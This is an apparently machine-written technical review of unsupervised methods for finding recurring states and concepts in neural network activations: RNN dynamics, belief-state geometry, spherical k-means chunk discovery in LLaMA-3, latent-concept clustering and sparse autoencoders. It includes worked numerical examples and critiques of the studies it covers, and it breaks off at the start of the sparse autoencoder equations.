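The agreement between networks might come from the task or from the way researchers train them. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, separated the two by training one network normally and then training a second with a penalty for resembling it. The loss for the second network was

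L′ = L + λS

where L is the error on the task, S measures how well the second network's activity linearly predicts the first's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They left out the part of the activity that drives the output, since any two networks that solve the task must share it.

On the three-bit memory task, the normally trained network developed the usual stable fixed points at the corners of a cube. The first penalised network held the eight memories in oscillating activity, with no stable fixed point for any of them. A third network, penalised for resembling either of the others, had fixed points at the corners, but they were unstable. On the task of remembering a direction, the first penalised network had no ring, and the pattern of activity that encoded the direction rotated during the delay.

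A network can therefore do the task without stable points. Ordinary training favours them, perhaps because they are simple. The penalised networks usually did somewhat worse under their training conditions, although some did better under heavy noise. These few networks, deliberately pushed away from the usual solution, show that a memory can last without any state that stays still, but not that such solutions are common. When a memory is held this way, a search for recurring states could split it into many.

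### States that are really places where motion slows

One might expect a network trained to imitate a process with discrete states to have a stable point for each state. A hidden Markov model is such a process. It moves at random between a few hidden states and emits a symbol at each step, with probabilities that depend on its current state. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to turn random noise into sequences with the same statistics as those from a hidden Markov model.

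Without input, each network settled at a single fixed point. With noise, its activity circled along a closed orbit, slowing in some regions and speeding up in others. The network produced a different output in each slow region, so it seemed to switch between discrete states even though its activity moved continuously.

To see how the switching worked, Torre and colleagues started the network from many places and counted the steps until its most likely output changed. They divided the space into three kinds of region:

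| Region | Average steps until the output changes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | More than 8 | The state lingers, and noise determines when it leaves |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 | Noise can push the state out of the cluster |
| Transition | Fewer than 2 | The state moves almost predictably to the next cluster |

In a network imitating a two-state model, two groups of three "kick neurons" switched on as the network's activity left a cluster. Silencing them trapped the activity in its current cluster, and doubling their activity made the network overshoot the next one. These interventions are good evidence that the motion is part of how the network works and not just an artifact of plotting.

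Clustering would find the slow places, which could reasonably be called states for many purposes, but their number did not always match the number of hidden states. For chains of up to five hidden states whose output probabilities changed gradually from one end to the other, the orbit gained no extra slow places. The network produced the finer differences by changing how its output weights lined up with the orbit. Fixed-point analysis also misses most of this mechanism because it normally sets varying inputs to zero, and the orbit disappears without noise.

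### Positions that encode beliefs

Hidden Markov models also provide a test in which theory predicts the shape of a network's activity. The network reads the symbols produced by the hidden Markov model and predicts the next one. It can't see the hidden state, so the best it can do is track the probability of each possible state. This set of probabilities is called a belief state.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, use the example of a process that repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who doesn't know where the cycle started gives each of the three positions a probability of ⅓. Suppose the first digit is 0. It is either the fixed 0, with probability ⅓, or a random digit that happened to be 0, with probability ⅙. The fixed 0 is twice as likely, so the observer now has a belief of ⅔ that a fixed 1 comes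 next and ⅓ that a fixed 0 does. If the next digit is 1, only the first possibility survives, and the observer knows that a random digit follows. In general, the belief η changes to

η′ = ηTₓ / (ηTₓ1)

when symbol x arrives. The entry in row i and column j of Tₓ is the probability that the process, when in state i, emits x and moves to state j. The 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each symbol always moves the belief by the same rule, wherever the belief happens to be.

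Beliefs about three hidden states can be drawn as points in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For one process, called Mess3, the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, which has detail at every scale, so no number of clusters is the right one. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences from this process and recorded its 64-number activation vectors. They used linear regression to find the plane in activation space that best matched the known beliefs, and the fractal appeared there. It emerged gradually during training and was still visible in data that the regression had not used. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point.

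Beliefs contain more than a prediction of the next symbol. In the example above, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 both at the start and after the digits 01, but the digit after next is certain to be 0 only in the second case. On another process with many such cases, distances between the transformer's activations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). R² is the share of variation explained, so 1 would be a perfect match.

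Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended this to six open language models that had not been trained on these processes, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave each model prompts of 20,000 letters generated by one of 40 hidden Markov models. Regression on the later activations recovered the beliefs with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, while shuffled beliefs gave very low scores. Replacing the activity for one belief with the activity for another shifted the model's predictions accordingly. But for most processes, the scores were also surprisingly high when the prompt contained only simpler patterns, so a high R² alone overstates how closely a model tracks the full process.

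In both cases, the researchers already knew the beliefs and used them as labels. Their results show that the geometry is present in the activity, but not that anyone could have found it without knowing what to look for. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that regression can produce apparent structure that isn't there, and leave unsupervised evidence for future work. Researchers can still use the known geometry to check the results of a label-free search.

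*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) describes such a search. The method groups related directions from a sparse autoencoder, then tests whether the activity in each group fits a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. On a small transformer trained on five independent processes at once, it found a separate group for each process. At the best of many settings, the groups predicted the true beliefs with an average R² of 0.61, ranging from 0.31 to 0.89. So a label-free method can recover part of this geometry, at least when the true beliefs are available to help judge which settings work.

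In the language model Gemma-2-9B, where there are no known correct answers to check against, the search produced 13 candidates. Levinson tested whether a token's position within the triangle predicted the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent in the group. Five candidates passed at least one of two versions of this test, and none of three randomly assembled groups did. This is weak evidence, because all three random groups would fail about 29% of the time even if passing had nothing to do with whether a group was random. The test also compares several coordinates with one latent, so a group could pass by combining unrelated distinctions. Levinson raises this possibility for the candidate with the strongest result.

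## How does unsupervised chunk discovery work in a large language model?

Discrete sequence chunking fails in a large network because two hidden states almost never match on every neuron. Wu and colleagues have two other methods for large networks. Population averaging needs labels because it averages the activity at places where a known word or concept occurs. Unsupervised chunk discovery needs no labels and compares whole activation vectors by direction, so two vectors can belong to the same unit even if they differ a little on every neuron.

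### The loss

The method learns a dictionary of K vectors, called atoms, each with as many numbers as an activation vector. The researcher chooses K, and training adjusts the atoms until, ideally, every activation vector has an atom that points in nearly the same direction.

The measure of direction is cosine similarity:

cos(D, X) = D·X / (‖D‖ ‖X‖)

To get D·X, we multiply the matching numbers in the two vectors and add up the products. ‖D‖ and ‖X‖ are the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it, so (1, 0) and (5, 0) have a similarity of 1.

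Suppose that one layer has produced M activation vectors. Training minimises the loss

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ)

For each activation vector Xₘ, the loss takes the similarity to whichever of the K atoms is closest in direction. It averages these similarities over all M vectors and negates the average, so a better fit gives a lower loss. The lowest possible loss is −1, when every activation vector has an atom pointing in exactly the same direction.

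### The same objective as spherical k-means

Wu and colleagues describe the task as finding clusters, and their loss is in fact the objective of an existing clustering algorithm, spherical k-means. To see why, hold the groups fixed for a moment. Let G be the group of activation vectors whose most similar atom is D. Divide each vector in G by its own length to get x̂ₘ, and add these up to get S. If D has length 1, the group's total similarity is

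Σ cos(D, Xₘ) = Σ D·x̂ₘ = D·S = ‖S‖ cos(D, S)

The length of S doesn't depend on D, so the total is largest when D points along S. The best atom is therefore S/‖S‖, the normalised sum of the group's normalised members.

Spherical k-means alternates between assigning each vector to its most similar atom and replacing each atom with the normalised sum of the vectors assigned to it. Neither step can lower the mean similarity between vectors and their atoms, so the algorithm eventually converges, though not always to the best solution.

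Here is an example with four activation vectors and two starting atoms, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Activation vector | Similarity to (1, 0) | Similarity to (0, 1) | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | First |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 | First |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | Second |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.6 | 0.8 | Second |

The best similarities are 1, 0.8, 1 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.90. The first group adds up to (1.8, 0.6), which has a length of about 1.897, and dividing by that length gives the new atom (0.949, 0.316). The second group adds up to (−0.6, 1.8), so its new atom is (−0.316, 0.949). All four vectors now have a similarity of about 0.949 to their atom, so the mean has risen from 0.90 to 0.949. None of them is closer to the other group's atom, so the search stops.

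A poor choice of starting atoms can spoil the result. With starting atoms (0.6, 0.8) and (0, −1), all four vectors are closer to the first. The second atom has no members, so it never moves. The first moves to the middle of all four vectors, and the search stops with a mean similarity of only 0.67. Training by small gradient steps has the same weakness, because the loss counts only the atom most similar to each vector. An atom that is never the most similar gets no gradient.

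Researchers developed spherical k-means around 2001 to group text documents by the words in them, and they called the centre of each group a "concept vector". The method ignores vector length because a long and a short document on the same subject should count as alike. *FlashHead* (2026), a method for speeding up a language model's choice of the next token, uses spherical k-means on the fixed vectors that represent tokens, citing evidence that their meaning lies mostly in their direction. That evidence may not apply to activation vectors from the middle of a model, where length might also carry information.

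The algorithm scales well to large sets of vectors. *FlashHead* sorted the 128,256 token vectors of a Llama-3.2 model into 8,016 groups in four hours on one graphics processor.

### LLaMA-3 reads *Emma*

Wu and colleagues tried the method on LLaMA-3-8B while it processed Jane Austen's *Emma* one sentence at a time. They trained a separate dictionary for each layer, with K = 2,000 atoms of d = 4,096 numbers each. Training the dictionaries for all 32 layers took about 90 hours of GPU time.

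Each layer has its own dictionary, which reduces a token's activity at that layer to one of 2,000 atoms. The token's path through the model then becomes a list of 32 atom numbers, one per layer. Because the dictionaries are separate, atom 17 in one layer has no connection with atom 17 in the next.

In plots of the novel's opening, tokens of the same kind, such as commas or adjectives, had similar chunk patterns in the early layers, but these patterns diverged in later layers. One would expect this if later layers add more information about context, so that a comma in one sentence becomes less like a comma in another.

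The choice of text limits what the search could find. *Emma* contains no computer code, for example, and hardly any language from after 1815. It is also out of copyright, so LLaMA-3 was probably trained on it. The model received one sentence at a time, without the earlier ones, so the search could not find units for a scene or a stage in the plot. Testing a dictionary trained on *Emma* on a different kind of book would show how many of its units reflect how the model handles English in general.

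### How closely the atoms fit

Wu and colleagues have published two descriptions of the fit, and they don't agree well. In the February 2025 version, they reported that the similarity between activation vectors in layer 10 and their closest atom was concentrated around 0.5. In the later version, they repeat this but also describe the similarities as having a single peak near 1, which they attribute to predictable tokens such as start and end markers.

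A shared start marker would explain the peak near 1. If every sentence opens with the same marker, no earlier tokens affect the marker's activation, so the activation is identical every time and one atom can match it perfectly. An untrained model would produce the same peak.

The markers may form the peak near 1 while ordinary tokens lie around 0.5, although the distribution would then have two peaks. The 0.5 may also be left over from the earlier version, because the plot it refers to now has a different caption, which describes each activation as having one dominant chunk and low similarity to the rest.

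Which figure is typical affects how much of an activation vector its atom explains. Even when the atom is scaled to fit the vector as closely as possible, a share of 1 − cos² of the vector's squared length remains unexplained. That share is about 10% at a similarity of 0.95. At 0.5, it is 75%, so most of what the model has computed about the token lies outside its unit. A group with an average similarity of 0.5 to its atom is also loose. The average similarity between its members is only 0.25, because ‖S‖² is the sum of the similarities of all pairs, including each vector paired with itself.

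Unrelated vectors can have a similarity of 0.5 to their atom, because training fits the atom to its own members. If a group has n members that are all at right angles to one another, S has length √n, and every member has a similarity of 1/√n to the atom. With four such members, that similarity is 0.5. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions, by comparison, usually have a similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

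The score is hard to interpret without the number of activation vectors per atom, because unrelated vectors score higher in smaller groups. *Emma* has roughly 160,000 words, or 80 per atom. Unrelated vectors in groups of that size would score about 0.11, or slightly more because the search picks the best groups, so a score of 0.5 would be well above that baseline. In a sample of 5,000 words, with 2.5 per atom, unrelated vectors would score about 0.63.

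Wu and colleagues also drew the most frequently chosen atom in layer 10 as an image. It looked more like two activation vectors from its own group than like one from outside the group. This resemblance was almost guaranteed, because they picked the two vectors for being closer to this atom than to any other.

### A direction that every activation shares

Activation vectors in a language model often share a large component, whatever the token. Cosine similarity compares the vectors' directions from the origin rather than from the average activation, so this shared component can make unrelated vectors look similar.

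The four vectors in the example above spread over an angle of 127 degrees, and a single atom for all of them scores 0.67 at best. Adding (3, 3) to each vector leaves the differences between them unchanged, but they now lie within 21 degrees of each other, and a single atom scores 0.99. A shared offset like this could also produce a high score in a real model, without any recurring concepts.

If the figure of 0.5 for layer 10 is right and training worked well, the problem is limited at that layer, because a single atom along a strongly dominant common direction would have scored higher. But a single atom might still score 0.4, for example, and the other 1,999 would then add very little. Running the method with K = 1 would show what a single atom scores and would take little compute. Subtracting the average activation before training would remove the common part.

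*The Signs Were Always There* avoids the problem by taking each neuron's sign relative to its mean. A neuron that is always positive then counts as "plus" only when it is more active than usual.

### Matching units to parts of speech

Wu and colleagues used labels only after training, to find out what the units stood for. They used a standard tagging program to give each of the first 5,000 words a part of speech from the Penn Treebank, a widely used set of grammatical tags. They then correlated every unit with every tag and reported the strongest correlation for each tag in each layer.

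Some of these correlations were very high, and Wu and colleagues conclude that some units respond purely to one part of speech, such as possessive nouns. The correlations were highest in the earlier layers but persisted in the later ones, which agrees with previous research on where language models process grammar.

The dictionary was built without the tags, so a strong match is some evidence that the groups follow something in the language, although the best of 2,000 correlations will be fairly high by chance. It is less clear that the groups follow grammar. The Penn Treebank has a tag for the possessive ending, which is nearly always 's, rather than for possessive nouns, and another tag for only the word "to". A unit that groups every 's together may match the possessive tag almost perfectly just because the spelling is the same.

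This kind of unit doesn't require training either, since even an untrained transformer starts from one fixed vector per token. Nouns and adjectives would be a better test, because these tags cover thousands of different words.

Wu and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks in their work on small recurrent networks, but they report no such comparison for this experiment. Running the search on LLaMA-3 with random weights would show how much of the correlation comes from training, and shuffling the tags among the words would show how much is due to chance.

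Wu and colleagues also report that most units are chosen a similar number of times, which is hard to reconcile with strong correlations for common tags. If commas made up 5% of the tokens and all 2,000 units were chosen equally often, each unit would cover 0.05% of the tokens, and it would take 100 units to cover the commas. A unit that responded only to commas would then miss 99% of them, and its correlation with the comma tag, counting the unit as on or off, would be about 0.10. Either the units that match common tags are chosen much more often than average, or the correlations use the degree of similarity to an atom instead of the choice of atom.

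### Changing the number of atoms

Wu and colleagues repeated the search with K between 500 and 8,000 at layers 4, 16 and 30. More atoms did not consistently lower the loss, and the strongest correlations with parts of speech changed little. They conclude that the method works about equally well across this range.

The flat loss is odd, though. Adding 7,500 atoms to the best possible dictionary of 500 cannot raise the loss on the training data and should almost always lower it, because each activation vector either keeps its old atom or switches to a more similar one. If the loss stays flat, training probably didn't reach the best large dictionary. Many atoms may never have been the most similar one to any activation vector, like (0, −1) in the example. The finding that units are about equally busy is evidence against this for K = 2,000, unless most units are hardly used. The loss curve could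 also be flat if the loss was measured on text not used to train the dictionary.

This leaves little basis for choosing 2,000. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025), which applies ordinary k-means to activation vectors, used an elbow curve to choose 1,000 clusters for tokens. With this method, the researcher plots the error against the number of clusters and looks for the point where adding more stops helping much, but there is no such point if the error doesn't fall.

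(Ordinary k-means uses straight-line distance, so it can separate two vectors that point the same way but have different lengths. When all the vectors have length 1, the two methods group them in the same way, because the squared distance between a vector and an atom is then 2 − 2cos.)

The units can also change while the score stays steady. Two dictionaries can have the same loss and the same best correlation with a tag but divide up the rest of the tokens quite differently.

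### A check on small recurrent networks

In the method's only test on data with a known pattern, Wu and colleagues applied it to a recurrent network trained on sequences with repeated ABCDs. It found chunks similar to those from discrete sequence chunking. It also found similar numbers of chunks in recurrent networks with different architectures, and these chunks lined up with the input in similar ways.

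The result shows that the loss can find recurring states when they are clearly present. But the test was easy, because the current letter feeds directly into the hidden state. The comparison between the two methods also relied on plots rather than a measure of agreement.

The sequences containing CDAB, AB and ABCD would be a harder test, because the network needs different states for the CD in CDAB and the CD in ABCD. If those states point in nearly the same direction, the loss doesn't favor giving them separate atoms. Kolen's objection to clustering also applies here, because the loss doesn't depend on what the network does next.

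### No order in time

The loss ignores the order of the activation vectors, so shuffling the rows of the table would not change the best dictionary. Context still has some influence because each activation vector contains some information about earlier tokens, but every unit describes a single moment. Unsupervised chunk discovery can therefore find only the four separate states in ABCD, not the four-step unit that discrete sequence chunking can find.

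In their February version, Wu and colleagues list two goals for future work, finding units that span several tokens and letting the data determine the number of units. One simple way to find longer units would be to list each token's atom number in text order and merge frequent pairs, as discrete sequence chunking does. This might work in a large model because it would match only one number per token instead of 4,096.

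On their laboratory's website, Wu and colleagues make the broader claims that the units are stable and that the method reveals "hidden modes and task phases" that labels miss. The *Emma* experiment doesn't test this, since the model was reading single sentences and had no task with phases. Their experiments on narrative scripts and on steering LLaMA-3's output used chunks found with labels.

### One unit for each token

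A chunk, as defined earlier, involves a chosen subset of neurons and has a boundary, but this method's units have neither. Cosine similarity uses all 4,096 neurons, and every activation vector goes to its most similar atom, however poor the match, so even a token unlike anything else in the book gets a unit.

Wu and colleagues say that the learned atoms lie in a sparse subspace, with their numbers centred near zero. If the atoms are sparse, the method might pick out the relevant neurons by itself. But numbers centred near zero aren't enough to show sparsity, because a random vector drawn from a bell curve around zero has them too. The size of the numbers doesn't show sparsity either. Halving every number in an atom leaves the loss unchanged, so their size may depend mostly on how training started.

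The bigger restriction, as with any simple grouping, is that each activation vector counts towards only one unit. If "cheese" opens a sentence and its closest atom stands for first words, the method doesn't record that cheese is a food. A separate atom could stand for foods that open sentences, but every such combination would need its own atom, and the 2,000 atoms would soon run out. If the typical similarity really is about 0.5, the other concepts might be in the unexplained 75%.

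*The Signs Were Always There* instead starts from one token and collects others with similar signs. It then splits this neighbourhood into groups, since the starting token may have several senses or belong to several categories, so one token can produce several concepts. It merges two concepts only if they describe the same thing and at least 90% of their combined members belong to both. According to the paper, a higher threshold produces more and finer concepts, so the researcher still influences how many there are, much as with K.

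### Work since 2025

The method's code is public, so other researchers can run the missing comparisons. In June 2026, the 2025 paper was still at the top of Wu's list of publications.

The most similar method from 2026 is *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, which also learns a dictionary of fixed size, called a codebook, and assigns each token exactly one entry. Unlike the loss above, it works on encoded activation vectors, and it averages the encoded vectors assigned to each entry to get the concept's vector. It then assigns tokens from new text to the learned entries, so researchers can check whether a concept found in one set of texts still makes sense in another.

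## How do other clustering methods group a language model's activations?

*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* belongs to a line of research that began with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022), Dalvi, Khan and colleagues wanted to find out what BERT had learned about language without limiting the search to categories linguists had already defined. They clustered its activation vectors for words in news articles and treated each cluster as a possible "latent concept". A cluster counted as a concept if people could work out what its words had in common.

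### Merging groups from the bottom up

Dalvi and colleagues used agglomerative clustering, a form of hierarchical clustering. Every vector starts as its own group, and the algorithm merges two groups at a time until K are left, where the researcher chooses K. Under the rule they used, Ward's criterion, each merge is the one that adds least to the total squared distance between the vectors and the means of their groups. Merging groups A and B, with a and b members and means m_A and m_B, adds

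ab / (a + b) · ‖m_A − m_B‖²

Suppose the vectors are just the numbers 1, 2, 6 and 8. Merging 1 and 2 adds 0.5 to the total squared distance between the numbers and their group means, less than merging any other pair would. Merging 6 and 8 then adds 2. The last merge joins the two pairs, whose means are 1.5 and 7, and adds 30.25. The merges form a tree, so a researcher can look at the two large groups or at the smaller ones inside them.

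The usual algorithm needs the distance between every pair of vectors, so doubling the number of vectors roughly quadruples the memory. Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors, which form about 20 billion pairs, require about 400 GB. They therefore cut their 5 million tokens to about 210,000 by removing function words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than 10 times.

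With K set to 1,000, three annotators judged 279 of the groups from BERT's last layer and found 243 (87%) meaningful. Some were finer than standard grammatical categories. For example, decimal numbers used as percentages were in a different group from those used for sums of money, although both have the same part of speech. Another group contained "housekeeper", "maid" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "aunt", an association that BERT presumably learned from its training text.

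Of the 174 labels the annotators created, 152 described meaning and only one described syntax. This is probably partly because the researchers had removed function words, which express much of English syntax.

### K-means

K-means alternates between the same two steps as the spherical version in the previous section, but uses straight-line distance and ordinary means. Each round compares each vector only with the K group centres, rather than with every other vector. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) applies k-means to each layer of models trained on program code.

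According to *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024), k-means assumes that groups are nearly round and similar in size. Words don't fit the size assumption well, since a few are very common and most are rare. In *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), which looks for words in recorded speech, bottom-up methods recovered the vocabulary better than k-means but scaled poorly.

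The shape of the groups can also matter. Dalvi and colleagues tried to extend their BERT groups to new text by assigning each token to the group with the nearest mean, but the results were inaccurate because the groups had irregular shapes. K-means cannot produce such groups because it always separates two groups with a flat boundary halfway between their centres.

### Learning a codebook

Vector Quantized Latent Concepts, or VQLC, keeps the nearest-centre rule but also learns a transformation of the activation vectors. It works as follows.

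1. **Encode.** A small network, the encoder, transforms each activation vector. It combines a linear map with a limited nonlinear correction.
2. **Choose an entry.** VQLC replaces the encoded vector with the nearest of 400 vectors in a codebook. At the start, these are encoded vectors chosen to lie far apart.
3. **Decode.** A second small network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activation vector from the codebook entry alone.
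4. **Train the two networks.** Training reduces the squared error of the rebuilt vector, plus 0.25 times the squared distance between the encoded vector and its entry. Choosing the nearest entry is a sudden jump with no useful gradient, so the training procedure passes the decoder's gradient straight to the encoder, as if the jump were not there.
5. **Move the entries.** Each entry moves towards the average of the encoded vectors that recently chose it.
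6. **Revive unused entries.** If no token chooses an entry for 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to an encoded vector that the current codebook fits badly.

For step 5, VQLC keeps two running totals for each entry e, a count n and a vector sum s. After each batch of tokens it updates them:

n ← 0.99n + 0.01 × (number of tokens that chose e)

s ← 0.99s + 0.01 × (sum of their encoded vectors)

e ← s / n

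Steps 2 and 5 amount to k-means on small batches, in a space that the encoder keeps adjusting. Step 6 deals with the problem, described in the previous section, that an atom stops learning if it is never the closest to any vector.

The researchers tested VQLC on 12 combinations of four models (BERT, RoBERTa, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B) and three classification tasks (sentiment in film reviews, toxic comments and news topics). They measured computing requirements on Qwen2.5-3B with the film reviews. The hierarchical method they compared it with comes from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) and follows the procedure of Dalvi and colleagues.

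| Method | Tokens | Time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQLC | 500,000 | about 9 minutes | 2.5 GB |
| K-means | 500,000 | about 7 minutes | 17.5 GB |
| Hierarchical | 200,000 | 3.5 hours for half as many tokens | 229 GB |

The hierarchical method failed on anything larger. VQLC uses less memory than k-means because it processes the tokens in small batches. K-means also has a small-batch version, which should narrow the gap.

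To compare the quality of the groups, the researchers removed a group's direction from the activation vector behind the model's decision and measured how much the model's confidence changed. VQLC did better than k-means, producing a larger change, in 7 of the 12 settings. K-means did better on the film-review and toxicity tasks with BERT and RoBERTa and on the news task with Qwen, always by less than 0.02. On all three Llama-2 tasks, VQLC's changes were about 2.5 times as large as those of k-means. About two-thirds of VQLC's average lead comes from the news task with BERT, where it scored 0.749 and k-means scored 0.504, so the lead is less general than the average suggests.

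All of these tests used activation vectors from the last layer, where much of the activity reflects the answer the model is about to give. They don't show what VQLC would find in the middle layers, or while a model is writing freely.

### Grouping by signs alone

*The Signs Were Always There* runs each token in the vocabulary through the model separately, preceded only by the marker that opens a text. It keeps only whether each neuron is above or below its mean, and measures the distance between two tokens by counting the neurons on which they differ. It then takes each token in turn as a starting point.

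1. Find the 60 tokens with the most similar signs.
2. Set aside the neurons on which at least 80% of these neighbours agree with the starting token, since they describe what the whole neighbourhood shares. Keep those on which at most 60% agree.
3. Apply agglomerative clustering to the remaining neurons, splitting the neighbourhood into at most 10 groups.
4. Accept a group if its shared signs make its members shorter to describe, by at least one bit per member more than for a random group of the same size.

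For "France", this separates words for its capital, such as "Paris" and "Parigi", from other countries, such as Spain and Italy.

The label-free score described earlier, which tests whether half of a group can be used to identify the other half, averaged between 0.985 and 1.000 across eight catalogues of concepts. The score is the probability that a held-out member ranks above a random word, so guessing would give 0.5. The test is fairly easy because a group of European countries, for example, only has to be distinguished from random words, not from other place names.

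One catalogue for the model Gemma 3-4B contains 422,645 concepts. It can have more concepts than the model has tokens (about 262,000) because one token can belong to many concepts. The paper reports an average overlap between concepts of 0.000, but this doesn't rule out near-duplicates, because almost any two of so many concepts will be unrelated. If every concept had 100 near-duplicates that shared 80% of its members, the average would still round to 0.000.

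The method reads each token alone, so "bank" has the same vector whether it refers to a river or to money. Concepts built from isolated tokens also applied to running text, but less accurately, with average scores between 0.82 and 0.96.

### Grouping sentences and comparing answers

Some concepts span more than one token. A model may spend a whole sentence checking an earlier result. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) grouped sentences written by nine models that reason in text before they answer. They collected 430,122 sentences from responses to exam-style questions and averaged the activation vectors of the tokens in each sentence.

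Venhoff and colleagues sorted these averages with a sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds a vector as a sum of a few atoms, one for each active latent. Researchers usually give such a network thousands of latents or more, but they used only 5 to 50 and allowed each sentence to activate at most three. With so few, the latents have to describe broad differences between sentences, and each serves as a category. Another language model then read example sentences from each category and gave it a name, such as "Applying Known Formulas" or "Stating Intermediate Results".

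For each model, Venhoff and colleagues tried ten dictionary sizes at each of six layers. A language model graded the results on whether the descriptions separated members from non-members, how well sentences fitted their categories and how distinct the categories were. The researchers had also tried to measure distinctness by comparing the atoms directly, but the cosine similarities were close to 1 in every configuration. The averaged sentences may share a large component, as individual activation vectors often do, and if so the categories differ only in the small remainder.

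Mallavarapu and Gu (2026), in *Sampling Reveals Style*, compared whole answers instead. They had a model answer the same prompt 30 times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ, and averaged the activation vectors over each answer. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the 30 averages vary most, and the perpendicular direction that captures the most remaining variation. This gives each answer a position on two axes rather than assigning it to a group.

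To name an axis, Mallavarapu and Gu pushed the model's activity in each direction along it while the model wrote new answers. Another language model then described the difference in one word, such as "formality". Separately, people listed the style controls they would like for each of 20 prompts. For Qwen3.5-4B, 72.8% of the axes matched a control people had listed. When the same analysis used numerical representations of the text alone, only 38.4% matched, which suggests that the model's activity contains information about style that is harder to get from the text.

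The figure for DeepSeek-7B-Chat was 35.3%. Differences in structure and formatting dominated that model's leading axes. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most and does not control for features such as answer length.

### What the researcher decides in advance

None of these methods uses labels to form its units, but each builds in several decisions.

| Source | Item | Layer | Basis for comparison | Number of units |
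|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Word in context | Each layer; people judged the last | Straight-line distance | 1,000 |
| *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* | Token in context | Last | Straight-line distance after encoding | 400 |
| *The Signs Were Always There* | Token on its own | Input embedding, or three-quarters of the way through | Number of matching signs | Depends on the merging threshold |
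| Venhoff and colleagues | Average over a sentence | Best of six | Fit to at most three atoms | 5 to 15 |
| Mallavarapu and Gu | Average over an answer | Second to last | Variation between answers | 2 axes |

The distance measure can change which vectors count as similar. Here are three invented vectors compared with (1, 0.2), assuming each neuron's average activation is zero.

| Vector | Straight-line distance | Cosine similarity | Matching signs |
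|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 4.08 | 1.00 | 2 of 2 |
| (1, −0.2) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 1 of 2 |
| (0.2, 1) | 1.13 | 0.38 | 2 of 2 |

The second vector is the closest by straight-line distance, and the first is the farthest. The first is a perfect match by cosine similarity. The first and third are both perfect matches by sign, even though they point in very different directions.

The layer also affects which groups clustering can find. In BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found that many groups at the input embedding were based on shared strings of letters, while groups that matched grammatical categories were more common in the middle and higher layers. Groups of words that begin a sentence appeared mainly in the last layers.

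### Why the data don't fix the number of groups

Researchers cannot choose K by minimizing the total squared distance to the group means, because that distance reaches zero when every vector has its own group. They therefore often use an elbow curve, like the one in the previous section.

An elbow can appear even when there are no groups. If points are spread evenly along a line, any division into groups is arbitrary. Cutting the line into K equal pieces leaves 1/K² of the original squared distance, which is 25% for two groups, 11% for three, 6% for four and 4% for five. The curve therefore bends sharply at two or three.

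Other criteria for choosing the number of groups penalise extra groups or look for gaps between them. Each gives a definite number, but that number depends on an assumption about what a group looks like. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compares several methods on language models' answers about 12 topics, using numerical representations of the text instead of the models' own activations. A method that models groups as bundles of similar directions produced between 22 and 41 groups, depending on the topic. When the researchers kept 256 numbers per answer instead of 128, the range became 20 to 52. A method based on dense regions gave 6 to 17 groups, and one based on a graph of similarities gave 4 to 23.

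Dalvi and colleagues tried two ways to choose the number of groups: the elbow method and the silhouette score, which compares a vector's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. Neither gave reliable results. They settled on 1,000 groups because that number avoided having many groups with over 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words.

Some methods don't require the researcher to choose K, but their other settings influence it. Agglomerative clustering can stop at a chosen distance, as in *To Word Senses and Beyond*. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses HDBSCAN, which finds dense regions and can leave isolated points ungrouped, but the researcher has to set the smallest group size. The sign method splits each neighbourhood in the way that gives the shortest description of the data, but the final number of concepts still depends on the merging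 threshold.

Testing the groups on a task gives some guidance on how many to use. With RoBERTa on news topics, VQLC's confidence score was 0.720 with 200 codebook entries, 0.729 with 400 and 0.712 with 800. This favours 400, but only narrowly and for one model and task. The grades that Venhoff and colleagues used kept rising as they added categories, so they too looked for an elbow. They placed it at 10 to 20 categories overall, and lower for some models.

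The same data may also have several good groupings. The annotators of the BERT groups judged that merging a group with its neighbour in the tree gave a meaningful result in 142 of 187 cases. The two groups of decimal numbers were one such pair. A researcher studying how BERT handles money would want to keep them separate, while one studying parts of speech could reasonably combine them.

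## How do sparse dictionaries differ from assigning each activation to one group?

When Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's activity, a token such as "4.50" could go into a group for amounts of money or a broader group for decimal numbers, depending on where they cut the cluster tree. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can describe the same token as both a decimal number and an amount of money, because it rebuilds each activation vector as a sum of several atoms.

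### The equations

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe the standard design. An encoder turns the activation vector x into a list of latents:

fᵢ = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)ᵢ

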